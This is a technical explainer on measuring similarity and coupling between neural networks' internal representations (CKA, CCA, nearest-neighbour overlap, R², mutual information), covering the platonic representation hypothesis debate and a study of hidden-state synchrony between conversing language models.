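# Measuring agreement between AI systems by comparing their internal representations

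## Activations, and the formulas used to compare them

Researchers compare the internal representations of two AI systems to measure how alike the systems are. They give both systems the same inputs, record the numbers each computes on the way from input to output, and reduce the two recordings to one score. In a related group of methods, they record two systems while the systems exchange messages or act in the same environment, and measure how well one recording predicts the other. Many of these methods come from neuroscience, where researchers use them to compare brains with one another and with computer models. Machine-learning researchers now apply them to neural networks, including AI agents, which take actions or produce messages in response to what they receive, often alongside other agents.

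People who deploy many agents at once would like to know whether those agents will work together, and to what end, before their behaviour makes it obvious. A score computed from the agents' internal representations seems to offer a way to find out. Such a score is easy to compute, but it is much harder to know what a high score is evidence of. Much of this difficulty can be seen in how the scores are defined.

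### From inputs to a table of numbers

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. The first layer turns the input into a list of numbers, the second turns that list into another, and so on up to the output. The list a layer computes for one input is called a hidden state, or activation. Each number in the list belongs to one unit of the layer, called a neuron, and the length of the list is the layer's width. The readout is the part of the network after a chosen layer, which turns that layer's hidden state into a choice or a piece of text.

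A single hidden state is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers run the network on a fixed set of inputs, called the probe dataset, and collect one layer's hidden states in a table with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than thirty measures, calls this table the network's representation at that layer. Measures of representational similarity compare two such tables whose rows stand for the same inputs in the same order.

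A language model produces a hidden state at each layer for every token (word or piece of a word) in a text, so researchers have to choose which tokens to use or how to combine them. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) uses the last token, the only position that draws on the whole text in models of this kind. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (Milano and Nolfi, 2026) averages over all the tokens.

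Potter and colleagues compared 23 openly available language models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Comparing two models with different numbers of layers gives a grid of scores, one for each pairing of a layer in the first with a layer in the second, and the overall score depends a good deal on how the grid is summarised. Averaging the whole grid gave 0.92 for the model phi-4 compared with itself, because most cells compare two different layers. Matching each layer with its best counterpart before averaging gives exactly 1 for any model compared with itself. The least similar pair, two Gemma 3 models of different sizes, scored 0.106 by the plain average and 0.288 by best match. The choice of probe dataset also matters. Potter and colleagues' scores on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, agreed relatively poorly with their scores on school mathematics problems.

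*Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) divides any such study into five components that the researcher controls: the data, the two systems, the measurements taken from them, the space into which the researcher maps those measurements, and the function that produces the score. A similarity score of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing all five.

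### Three things called "alignment"

Researchers use the word "alignment" for at least three different things, so a reader moving between papers can easily mistake a conclusion about one for a conclusion about another.

Representational similarity is how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. Muttenthaler and colleagues call this representational alignment and list other names for it, including latent space alignment, concept alignment, systems alignment and model alignment. Milano and Nolfi use "alignment" in this sense when they check whether a sentence has the same nearest neighbours in two models.

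Coupling is statistical dependence between two agents' hidden states, so knowing one helps predict the other. In neuroscience, speaker-listener neural alignment means that activity in a listener's brain follows activity in a storyteller's brain. In the experiments that Muttenthaler and colleagues review, this alignment appeared only when the listener understood the speaker. *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) looks for a counterpart in pairs of language models.

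Two agents have goal agreement when they prefer the same outcomes in the world, including in cases where their interests could conflict. This is close to the everyday meaning of "alignment". *Investigating social alignment via mirroring in a system of interacting language models* (2024) starts from that meaning, describing alignment as individuals sharing a common goal or perspective. "Value alignment", the aim of building AI systems that act on human values, is also a form of goal agreement.

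None of the three implies another by definition. Two bidders at an auction may see a painting the same way and each want to own it. A prison guard and a prisoner planning an escape closely track each other's actions, which is coupling, but they have opposite aims. The three may still be linked in practice. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) treats representational alignment and value alignment as separate quantities and tests whether the first helps with the second. It reports that agents with more human-like representations learned human value functions faster. Stating such a result requires separate definitions of the two quantities, so the three more specific terms will replace "alignment" here.

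### Cosine similarity

The simplest way to compare two lists of numbers is to treat each as an arrow and measure the angle between them. For vectors a and b of equal length, cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

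In high dimensions, unlike in two or three, even a small cosine can be far from what chance would produce. Two vectors that point in independent random directions in d dimensions have a cosine of 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For a width of 4,096, which is common in language models, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations from the average. A large cosine can be uninformative if every hidden state in a layer contains the same large constant vector, because any two of them then have a cosine near 1 whatever the inputs were.

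A cosine is well defined within one network, where the 17th neuron is the same neuron for every input, but it is not a meaningful comparison between two separately trained networks. As *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes, there is no natural correspondence between the hidden neurons of different networks. Their 17th neurons share only a position in an arbitrary ordering. Shuffling the neurons of a layer, and the next layer's weights to match, produces a network with identical outputs whose hidden states have entirely different cosines with the originals. If one network is 4,096 neurons wide and the other 5,120, the formula does not even apply, because the entries do not pair up.

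The cosine between the hidden states of two separately trained models would be near 0 whether or not the models encode the same things. Klabunde and colleagues describe a fix called aligned cosine similarity, which finds the rotation that best maps one model's hidden states onto the other's and then takes cosines. This works when the hidden states have the same width, but a rotation in thousands of dimensions has so many free parameters that a careful study fits it on some inputs and scores it on others.

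### Centered kernel alignment

The other approach is to compare which inputs each network represents similarly. This works even though the neurons of the two networks do not correspond, because both networks receive the same inputs. We measure how similar the hidden states for different inputs are within each network, then compare the two patterns. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for doing this with neural networks, and CKA has become one of the most popular measures. The linear version takes four steps.

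1. Centre the data. Take the table of each network and subtract from every column its mean over the n inputs. Call the centred tables X and Y. They both have n rows, and their widths may differ.
2. Form the matrices of similarities between inputs, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry of K in row i and column j is the dot product of the first network's hidden states for inputs i and j. Both matrices have n rows and n columns, whatever the widths of the networks.
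3. Multiply K and L entry by entry and add everything up. This overlap is large when pairs of inputs with a high dot product in one network also have a high dot product in the other.
4. Divide the overlap by the size of K and the size of L, where the size ‖M‖ of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

The result is

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

and it runs from 0 to 1. The right-hand form gives the same number and is quicker to compute when there are more inputs than neurons. The overlap in step 3, up to a constant, goes by the name of Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. Formally the whole thing is a cosine again, as *Contravariance Theory* (2026) describes it, only now between two matrices whose entries do correspond. "Kernel" refers to the dot product in step 2, which one can swap for another similarity function. A common alternative,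 the RBF kernel, falls off with the distance between two points, and with a narrow setting it emphasises local structure, according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026). Kornblith and colleagues found little difference between the two kernels in most of their experiments.

A small example shows how far plain cosine and CKA can disagree. Model A represents three inputs as three points in the plane, and model B represents the same inputs as those points rotated by 90 degrees.

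| Input | Model A | Model B | Cosine between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 0 |

The two models show no similarity when their activations are compared input by input. Both columns of each model already add up to zero, so centring changes nothing in the CKA calculation. Model A's similarity matrix has the rows (1, 0, −1), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). Model B has the same matrix, because its points are model A's points rotated, and rotation preserves dot products. The overlap is the sum of the squared entries, which is 10. Each matrix has size √10, so CKA = 10 / (√10 × √10) = 1.

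Linear CKA stays exactly where it is when one

- rotates or reflects the hidden states, which includes shuffling the neurons;
- multiplies all of them by the same positive number;
- adds the same constant vector to all of them, since centring takes it out again.

Stretching some directions more than others does change CKA. Tripling the first coordinate of model A, so that the points become (3, 0), (0, 1) and (−3, −1), lowers its CKA with the original to 0.85. Adding a duplicate of the first neuron instead lowers it to 0.97, although the duplicate adds no new information.

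Researchers disagree about whether a measure should react to such changes. The next layer multiplies a layer's output by a weight matrix W, so multiplying the output by any invertible matrix A and the weights by its inverse leaves the rest of the network's computation unchanged. The researchers who introduced SVCCA, an earlier method, concluded in 2017 that a good measure should ignore all such changes. Kornblith and colleagues disagree. They prove that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a measure that ignores these changes gives the same score to every representation of full rank, which makes it useless for wide networks. They also argue that scale carries information, because gradient descent learns high-variance directions first and networks trained from different random starting points end up with similar large directions. Stretching may therefore leave what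 a finished network computes unchanged while still changing how it encodes things. *Contravariance Theory* concludes that two representations can be equivalent for a task without a high raw CKA score.

To support their choice, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image-recognition networks of the same ten-layer design from different random starting weights. For each layer in one network, they found the layer in another that scored as most similar. Linear CKA picked the layer in the same position 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and 15.1% for the best of several measures based on canonical correlation. The test assumes that layers in the same position do the same job, which is reasonable for identical designs. The gap does not seem to be universal. On Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, every measure did passably, and one of the canonical-correlation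 measures did slightly better than linear CKA.

Linear CKA weights the match between a direction in one network and a direction in the other by the product of their variances, so high-variance directions dominate the score. If two networks share one direction, and each also has a second direction, unrelated to the other's, with a hundredth of the variance, their CKA is 0.9999. So if something that drives an agent's choices lies in a low-variance direction, two agents can differ in it completely with hardly any effect on the score. Kornblith and colleagues found that the directions two trained networks shared were mostly the high-variance ones. In the last layer before the output, the networks shared about ten directions, the same as the number of categories in the dataset.

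The other property is an upward bias when the probe dataset is small. Every input is perfectly similar to itself, so the diagonals of K and L are large for any pair of networks and contribute overlap unrelated to agreement. For two tables of independent random noise with n rows and p columns, CKA is roughly p / (n + p), which is 0.80 with 1,000 inputs and 4,096 neurons. Real networks concentrate their variance in far fewer directions than they have neurons, so for them p should be read as the effective number of directions. With 50 effective directions, the inflation is only about 0.05, but the bias can still be enough to get the direction of a result wrong. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that ordinary CKA rose when noise was added to a representation or when the inputs were shuffled so that they no longer matched.

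The usual correction leaves out the diagonals and adjusts the remaining terms. Corrected scores can fall slightly below 0, and a value near 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator of CKA is entirely free of bias, so corrections can only reduce it. They propose using the squared distance between the two centred similarity patterns, without the normalisation in step 4. That quantity has an unbiased estimator, and the error bound shrinks with the number of inputs and neurons at a rate that does not depend on how complex the space of possible inputs is. Unlike CKA, however, it depends on the scale of the hidden states. For published CKA scores, the first things to check are the number of inputs and whether the researchers used a corrected version. Potter and colleagues, with 817 to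 1,319 inputs per dataset, relied mainly on the uncorrected linear version but checked that corrected versions gave consistent results.

A similarity score covers only the inputs in the probe dataset, and no correction can change that. Two networks may represent Wikipedia passages similarly but represent contracts, threats or offers of a bribe quite differently.

### Other scores for the same comparison

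Representational similarity analysis (RSA) is an older method from neuroscience that is related to CKA. It builds a matrix of similarities between inputs for each system, lists the entries below each diagonal, and correlates the two lists. The original version uses ordinary correlation to build each matrix and rank correlation to compare them, so the final comparison depends only on the order of the similarities. Xiong and colleagues note that with squared distances and suitable centring, RSA and CKA rest on the same underlying comparison.

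Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first network's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Any invertible linear change to the activations leaves the result the same, so model A with its first coordinate tripled would still score 1. SVCCA applies CCA after discarding low-variance directions, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance. Linear CKA amounts to a CCA that weights each pair of directions by the variance they carry.

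Nearest-neighbour overlap measures only how much two networks agree on which inputs are most similar. For each input, one lists the k inputs with the most similar hidden states in each network, then divides the number of inputs on both lists by the number on at least one. If k is 10 and the lists share 5 inputs, that input scores 5/15, or a third. The final score is the average over inputs. Two networks can score well while their CKA is modest, because the overlap doesn't take into account the large-scale arrangement of the hidden states. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle* describes overlap as the more permissive notion and uses it only to corroborate corrected CKA.

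All of these measures compare networks' internal activations. Functional similarity instead compares two networks' outputs on the same inputs, and Klabunde and colleagues warn that one should not in general expect the two kinds of score to correlate.

### Coupling: R² and mutual information

For coupling the table has the same shape and a different meaning. Each row now pairs what agent 1 computed with what agent 2 computed at one moment, such as a turn in a conversation or a time step in a game. The two agents need not have received the same input in that row, and normally they have not. (Trust weights, numbers that set how much one agent relies on another's messages, are something else again: part of how an agent works, and no measurement of its hidden states.)

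The most common measure is the R² of a linear regression. One looks for the matrix B that best predicts the second agent's centred hidden states Y from the first agent's X, and reports the share of the variance that the prediction accounts for:

R² = 1 − ‖Y − XB‖² / ‖Y‖²

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that X predicts no better than guessing the average. R² depends on which agent is used to predict the other. If agent 1's hidden states contain everything in agent 2's and more, they predict agent 2's perfectly, but the reverse prediction is imperfect. Overfitting is also a serious problem. With 4,096 neurons as predictors and only 1,000 rows, a linear fit can nearly always reproduce the data exactly, even if the two sets of hidden states are unrelated. R² is therefore only informative on rows left out of the fit, where it can fall below 0.

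The same formula is also used to measure representational similarity. It measures how close one network's encoding is to a linear transformation of another's when applied to their hidden states for a shared probe dataset, but it measures coupling when applied to recordings of an interaction. Readers can't tell from the value alone which was measured, so they have to check where the rows came from.

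Mutual information drops the restriction to straight-line relationships. For hidden states H₁ and H₂, *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) uses the standard definition

I(H₁; H₂) = E[ log p(h₁, h₂) / (p(h₁) p(h₂)) ] = H(H₁) + H(H₂) − H(H₁, H₂)

where p is probability, E is the average over rows and H( ) is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable. In words, it is how much knowing one hidden state reduces uncertainty about the other. It is 0 exactly when the two are independent. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin.

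Mutual information can detect nonlinear relationships that R² misses, as an example with one neuron per agent shows. Suppose agent 1's neuron takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and agent 2's neuron takes the values 1, −2 and 1 in the same rows. Agent 1's value determines agent 2's, but the best straight line through the points is flat, so R² is 0. CKA is also 0. Mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is all the uncertainty about agent 2's value. However, one has to estimate mutual information from samples, by sorting hidden states into bins or by measuring distances between neighbouring points, and both methods are difficult in thousands of dimensions.

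As Kornblith and colleagues argue, mutual information is close to useless as a measure of representational similarity. In the earlier example, models A and B receive three equally likely inputs, and the mutual information between the models is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. It would be the same for any two networks that keep the three inputs apart, however differently they arrange them, because it reflects only whether one network's hidden state reveals which input the other received.

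Two copies of one network show how mutual information differs from similarity. On a shared probe dataset, they score a CKA of 1 because their activation tables are identical. If each copy instead receives its own independent stream of inputs, the hidden states of one reveal nothing about those of the other, so the mutual information between them is 0. If both copies receive the same stream, mutual information rises to its highest possible value, even though the copies never communicate.

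The main mistake in reading coupling scores is to treat a high score as proof that one agent influences another. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* stresses that mutual information is observational, so a large value may come from direct interaction, indirect coupling, common input, shared labels, or any mixture of them. R² has the same limitation even though it is directional, because one agent's states can be easier to predict from the other's than the reverse without being influenced by them. To show influence, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by changing what one agent sends while holding everything else fixed, and then check whether the other agent's hidden states change.

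## Separately trained models that come to resemble each other

Unrelated networks often have similarity scores well above zero, which makes a high score between two agents hard to interpret. Networks that different teams built on different data, and even on different kinds of data, represent many inputs in partly the same way. Researchers disagree about how much of this resemblance is real and how much comes from the way they compute the scores.

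### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a single statistical model of the reality behind the data. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Under the hypothesis, images and sentences are like those shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should arrive at the same representation of the reality behind them.

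Some of the evidence dated from 2015, when researchers joined the early layers of one image-recognition network to the later layers of another through a simple learned map and found that the hybrid still worked well. Huh and colleagues also made their own measurements, using a score called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. The only difference from the overlap score in the previous section is that this one divides the number of shared neighbours by k, the length of each list. Two lists of ten that share five neighbours therefore score a half instead of a third.

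"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. The models that did well on a wide set of benchmark tasks resembled one another closely, while the weak ones varied more. The paper then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. The score measured whether pictures that were close together in the vision model's representations had captions that were close together in the language model's. The score rose roughly linearly with the language model's skill at predicting text. It was higher for CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with their captions, and fell after CLIP was trained further on image classification alone.

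Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence:

- Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for one. Each new task or training example rules some out.
- If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to get close to it, while smaller ones end up with different approximations.
- Many representations could fit the same data, but training favours simple ones, and this bias may grow with the size of the network.

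The second reason depends on there being one best representation. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) studied linear autoencoders, small networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. These have infinitely many best representations, because the reconstruction step can undo any invertible linear change to the compressed form without losing accuracy. They trained pairs of these networks from different starting points and counted a pair as agreeing if its CKA was within 0.01 of 1. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs agreed at any sample size, and none of 500 agreed in the limit of unlimited data. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples upward. At least in this model, more data alone did not produce convergence, which depended on a preference for simple solutions.

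There is also a mathematical argument. Suppose that the world is a sequence of events, and that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. A network learns to tell whether two observations a and b occurred close together in time. Under suitable conditions, the best it can do is to make the dot product of their hidden states equal to

log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ] + constant,

which measures how much more often a occurs near b than it does in general. Pictures and descriptions correspond one to one with events, so these probabilities are the same for both. A vision network and a language network would therefore reach the same table of similarities between inputs.

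Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues give the examples of watching a total solar eclipse, which words may not capture, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to draw. They expect such gaps to limit how closely vision and language models can resemble each other, and found that more detailed captions raised the similarity score. They also say that some of the convergence may come from researchers' shared habits and hardware, and that systems built for one narrow purpose may not converge at all. Their highest vision–language score was only about 0.16, meaning that the models shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real disagreement.

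### What unrelated networks score by chance

Networks with nothing in common can still get a positive similarity score, and bigger networks tend to get a higher one. This matters a great deal for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that models' representations become more alike as the models grow. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* identifies two causes of these inflated scores.

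One is width relative to sample size, which causes the upward bias in CKA described in the previous section. Shi and colleagues show that if one model's inputs are shuffled so that they no longer match the other's, the average CKA over all shufflings is exactly √(D₁D₂) / (n − 1), where n is the number of inputs and D₁ and D₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions in the two layers. With 1,024 inputs, two layers with 200 effective dimensions each get 0.20 on average. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the chance level is k / (n − 1) at any width, where k is the number of neighbours. With ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs, that is just under 0.01, so an overlap of 0.16 is low but far above chance.

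The other cause is the search over layers. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often score every pair of layers and report the highest score. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs, any of which could score high by chance. In simulations with pure noise, the highest CKA kept rising as the number of layers went from 2 to 128. Deeper models are usually wider too, so both effects raise their scores.

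*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* corrects for both by repeating the whole analysis on mismatched data:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the maximum, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers, and find the new maximum. Repeat this a few hundred times.
3. Take the value τ that only about 5% of the maxima exceed.
4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

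A pair of small models with a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20 gets a calibrated score of 0.25. A pair of larger models with a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40 gets 0.17. Calibration therefore reverses which pair looks more alike.

Calibration changed the 2024 result substantially. Across 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model, the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that is sensitive only to short distances showed no similarity after calibration. The paper concludes with a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart the items are.

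The corrected form of CKA is another remedy besides shuffling. Its average over all shufflings is exactly 0, and it seems to work well when there are many inputs. In *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), the corrected score for shuffled pairs was at most 0.00054 with 25,000 inputs and layers of 1,024 and 2,048 neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) explains that a second bias remains in the formula's denominator if researchers record only a sample of the neurons, as they must with brains. Xiong and colleagues add that a zero point from shuffling can prevent overconfident claims but doesn't remove the bias from seeing only some of the inputs or neurons.

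*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a more philosophical doubt: larger models have more accidental correlations between them, which may explain some of the reported convergence. Convergence measured by nearest-neighbour overlap remains after calibration, which answers much of this doubt for that measure. Calibration doesn't address the paper's further point that calling something a representation of reality requires knowing how the network uses it.

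### The same relations at different distances

The Aristotelian conclusion rests on comparing two measures that differ in two ways. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and uses only which items are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why one trend remains after calibration and the other fades.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) set out to separate them. They used the same 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models, and calibrated every score with 500 shufflings. Their local measure was overlap among ten nearest neighbours. For a global measure that ignores distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, which is built by adding links between items from shortest to longest, skipping any link between two items that already have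 a path between them. The finished tree connects all the items with 1,023 links, and the score is the share of those links that appear in both models' trees.

All 204 pairs scored above chance on both measures, and both scores generally rose with model size. They then asked for agreement on distance as well. They rescaled each model's distances by a typical large distance in that model, so that overall scale didn't matter, and gave each shared link a weight of

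exp( −|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models. (This τ is a tolerance and has nothing to do with the threshold above.) A small τ punishes even slight mismatches.

| Tolerance τ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Local score remaining | Global score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

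The scores were bound to fall, since the weights can only lower them, and the last row looks worse than it is. By a rough calculation, all three local figures are consistent with an average mismatch of about 17% in the lengths of shared links. Whether that is a large error depends on how much distances vary. The rise with model size also flattened as the tolerance shrank, which is better evidence than the fall in scores, and statistical tests within model families confirmed the flattening for both measures. Larger models agreed more on which items belong together, but there was much less sign that they agreed more on exact distances. The weakening also appeared with cosine similarity in place of distance, with another definition of distance, and in 143 pairs of a video model and a language model.

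Local and global scores differed mainly at the strictest settings. At a τ of 0.001, all 204 pairs still scored above chance locally, and 85.3% did globally. At 0.0001, the shares were 89.7% and 40.2%. You et al. conclude that the important contrast is between relations and distances, and that relations converge globally as well as locally.

### Disputes about global structure

Shi and colleagues accept much of this but doubt that the spanning tree is a global measure in practice. The link from an item to its nearest neighbour is the shortest link leaving that item, so the tree always contains it. In the vision–language pairs they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links the two trees shared. The strong correlation between the local and global scores (0.968) is therefore unsurprising, because both scores mostly count the same thing. The remaining links, which join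 one cluster of neighbours to another, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that they match more often in larger models, as global convergence would require.

They also found a problem with the calibration that had seemed to rule out a trend in CKA. The threshold is based on the maximum over all layer pairs, so it depends on the layers with the highest chance score, which may not be the layers that produced the real maximum. In the example above, the larger pair of models had a raw score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, which gave a calibrated score of 0.17. If the 0.50 came from two layers with a threshold of only 0.10, calibrating those layers alone would give 0.44. The procedure is still a sound test of whether two models are related at all, but it can understate how strongly large models are related.

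Shi and colleagues checked this on four families of language models. The figures below are rank correlations between CKA and model size, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared or reversed where the chance score grew at least as fast as the raw score, and remained where the chance score grew more slowly. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, the calibrated trend kept its original sign in all four families. The data are limited, with only three model sizes for LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, and the trends can also depend on how extreme activations are handled. For BLOOMZ at middle depth, the trend in CKA was 0.70 when they clipped extreme activations before comparing models, as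 Huh and colleagues had done, and −1.00 without clipping. The trend in nearest-neighbour overlap also reversed. Whether large-scale structure converges seems to be an open question, and there is some reason to doubt a single trend line for either measure.

### Broad categories and fine detail

Even the nearest-neighbour result depends on how many items the models can choose from. Among 1,024 assorted Wikipedia pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other vehicle. Among a million, a vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model can find a caption about the same make of car, so the two models can reasonably choose different neighbours.

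In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew from 1,024 items to 15 million, when each item's ten nearest neighbours were compared. The overlap expected by chance also fell, so 0.008 is still far above chance, but it means that the models share fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 after the same increase in collection size.

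The vision–language score stayed stable when the neighbourhood was kept at 1% of the collection's size, close to the original experiment's ten neighbours out of 1,024. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the change in the neighbourhood's relative size, and Koepke and colleagues would probably not object. The two groups disagree mainly about what should count as convergence. Vision and language models agree on broad categories and differ on the arrangement within them, which rules out one shared representation but is compatible with a more modest claim of convergence.

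Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to test whether the 2024 trend had continued. It had not continued on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, where a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' similarity to DINOv2 less accurately than guessing their average similarity would have. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to plain text prediction.

### Choosing a comparison for two agents

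Most of this debate concerns vision and language models because their training data have little in common, which makes them a hard test. By contrast, two agents built on language models have usually been trained on much of the same text, and to predict it in much the same way. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from different families detailed captions of photographs, and compared how each model ordered the similarities among captions of the same kind of object. The models' orderings correlated at 0.94 to 0.98, although none of the models had interacted with another. A score of 0.95 between two agents on such a test would therefore show only that both were language models.

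Shuffling the inputs tests only whether two models are related at all. All 204 vision–language pairs passed this test when similarity was measured by nearest-neighbour overlap, and almost any two competent agents would pass it. Showing that two agents are unusually alike requires comparing them with other agents that had similar training and do similar work.

The inputs can also produce a high baseline. Milano and Nolfi trained an agent to follow written instructions in BabyAI, a simple simulated grid world, and compared its representations of the instructions with those of other models. On a score based on the 15 nearest items, it matched several language models at 0.70 to 0.73, almost as well as they matched each other, which is a useful upper comparison. This is impressive for a network that learned language only through action. But there were only 108 instructions, each combining one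 of six verb phrases, one of three objects and one of six colours. Every instruction has 12 others that differ from it in only one part, so two encoders that only counted matching parts would agree on at least 12 of its 15 nearest neighbours. Before attributing the resemblance to the agent's experience of acting, one would want to know how well such an encoder matches the language models.

The right comparison depends on the claim. If two agents score 0.90 after working together for a month, and someone suspects that the collaboration has made them more alike, their score should be compared with those of pairs built from the same two models, with the same tools and a similar workload, that never worked together. If those pairs score between 0.87 and 0.93, the collaboration has had no visible effect on the score. If they score between 0.70 and 0.75, something has changed, though it may only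 be that the agents now share a vocabulary. The baseline also makes it hard to infer shared goals from a high score, since two agents with opposed goals start from the same baseline.

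## Predicting one language model's activations from its partner's

The networks in the previous section resembled one another without interacting. Zhang and colleagues instead recorded pairs of language models during conversations and asked how well one model's hidden states predict its partner's. They call this measure of coupling neural synchrony, after the finding that people's brain activity synchronises when they talk or work together, and they say the term is a metaphor when applied to language models. They claim that synchrony depends on the models really interacting, and that pairs with more of it perform better socially.

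### The conversations

The conversations took place in SOTOPIA, a role-playing environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built from 90 scenarios and 40 characters. Both agents read a description of the scene. Each receives a goal that the other can't see, and a character with a personality, values and a secret. In one scenario, two friends are choosing music at home. One has the goal of listening to a favourite band's new album, and the other of listening to quiet classical music after a stressful day. The agents take turns to speak, gesture or act until one leaves or they reach a turn limit, which Zhang and colleagues set at eight.

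Each scenario has five pairs of characters, for a total of 450 tasks, and Zhang and colleagues ran each task with three random seeds. They used six open models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters each, three from the Mistral family and three from the Llama family. Pairing every model with itself and with every other gives 21 model pairs, six within each family and nine mixed. These models are small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

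Just before a model wrote each message, the researchers recorded its hidden state at every layer for the last token of its prompt. The prompt contained the agent's own profile and goal, followed by the conversation so far.

### Building the score

Each agent's hidden state is used to predict its partner's state one message later. Suppose agent A speaks first in each round and agent B replies. To predict B, one pairs A's hidden state with B's from the same round, and to predict A, one pairs B's hidden state with A's from the next round. Computing the score, SyncR², then takes six steps.

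1. Choose one layer of A and one layer of B. Put A's hidden states in a table X and B's in a table Y, and use 80% of the rows to find the weights W and constants b that minimise ‖Y − XW − 1b‖² + λ‖W‖². The first term is the prediction error and the second is a penalty on large weights, with λ set to 0.1. This is called ridge regression.
2. Compute R² on the other 20% of the rows. Rows from one conversation all go on the same side of the split.
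3. Repeat this for every pair of layers. For each layer of A, keep only the R² of the layer of B that it predicts best.
4. Replace any negative value with 0.
5. Average over the layers of A.
6. Do the same from B to A, and average the two directions.

Steps 3 to 5 amount to

SyncR²(A→B) = (1/L) Σ max(0, best R² for layer l of A),

where L is the number of layers in A and the sum runs over those layers. With two layers in each model, the calculation might look like this:

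| | R² for B's layer 1 | R² for B's layer 2 | Best | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's layer 1 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A's layer 2 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The score from A to B is 0.10. If the score from B to A is 0.20, SyncR² is 0.15.

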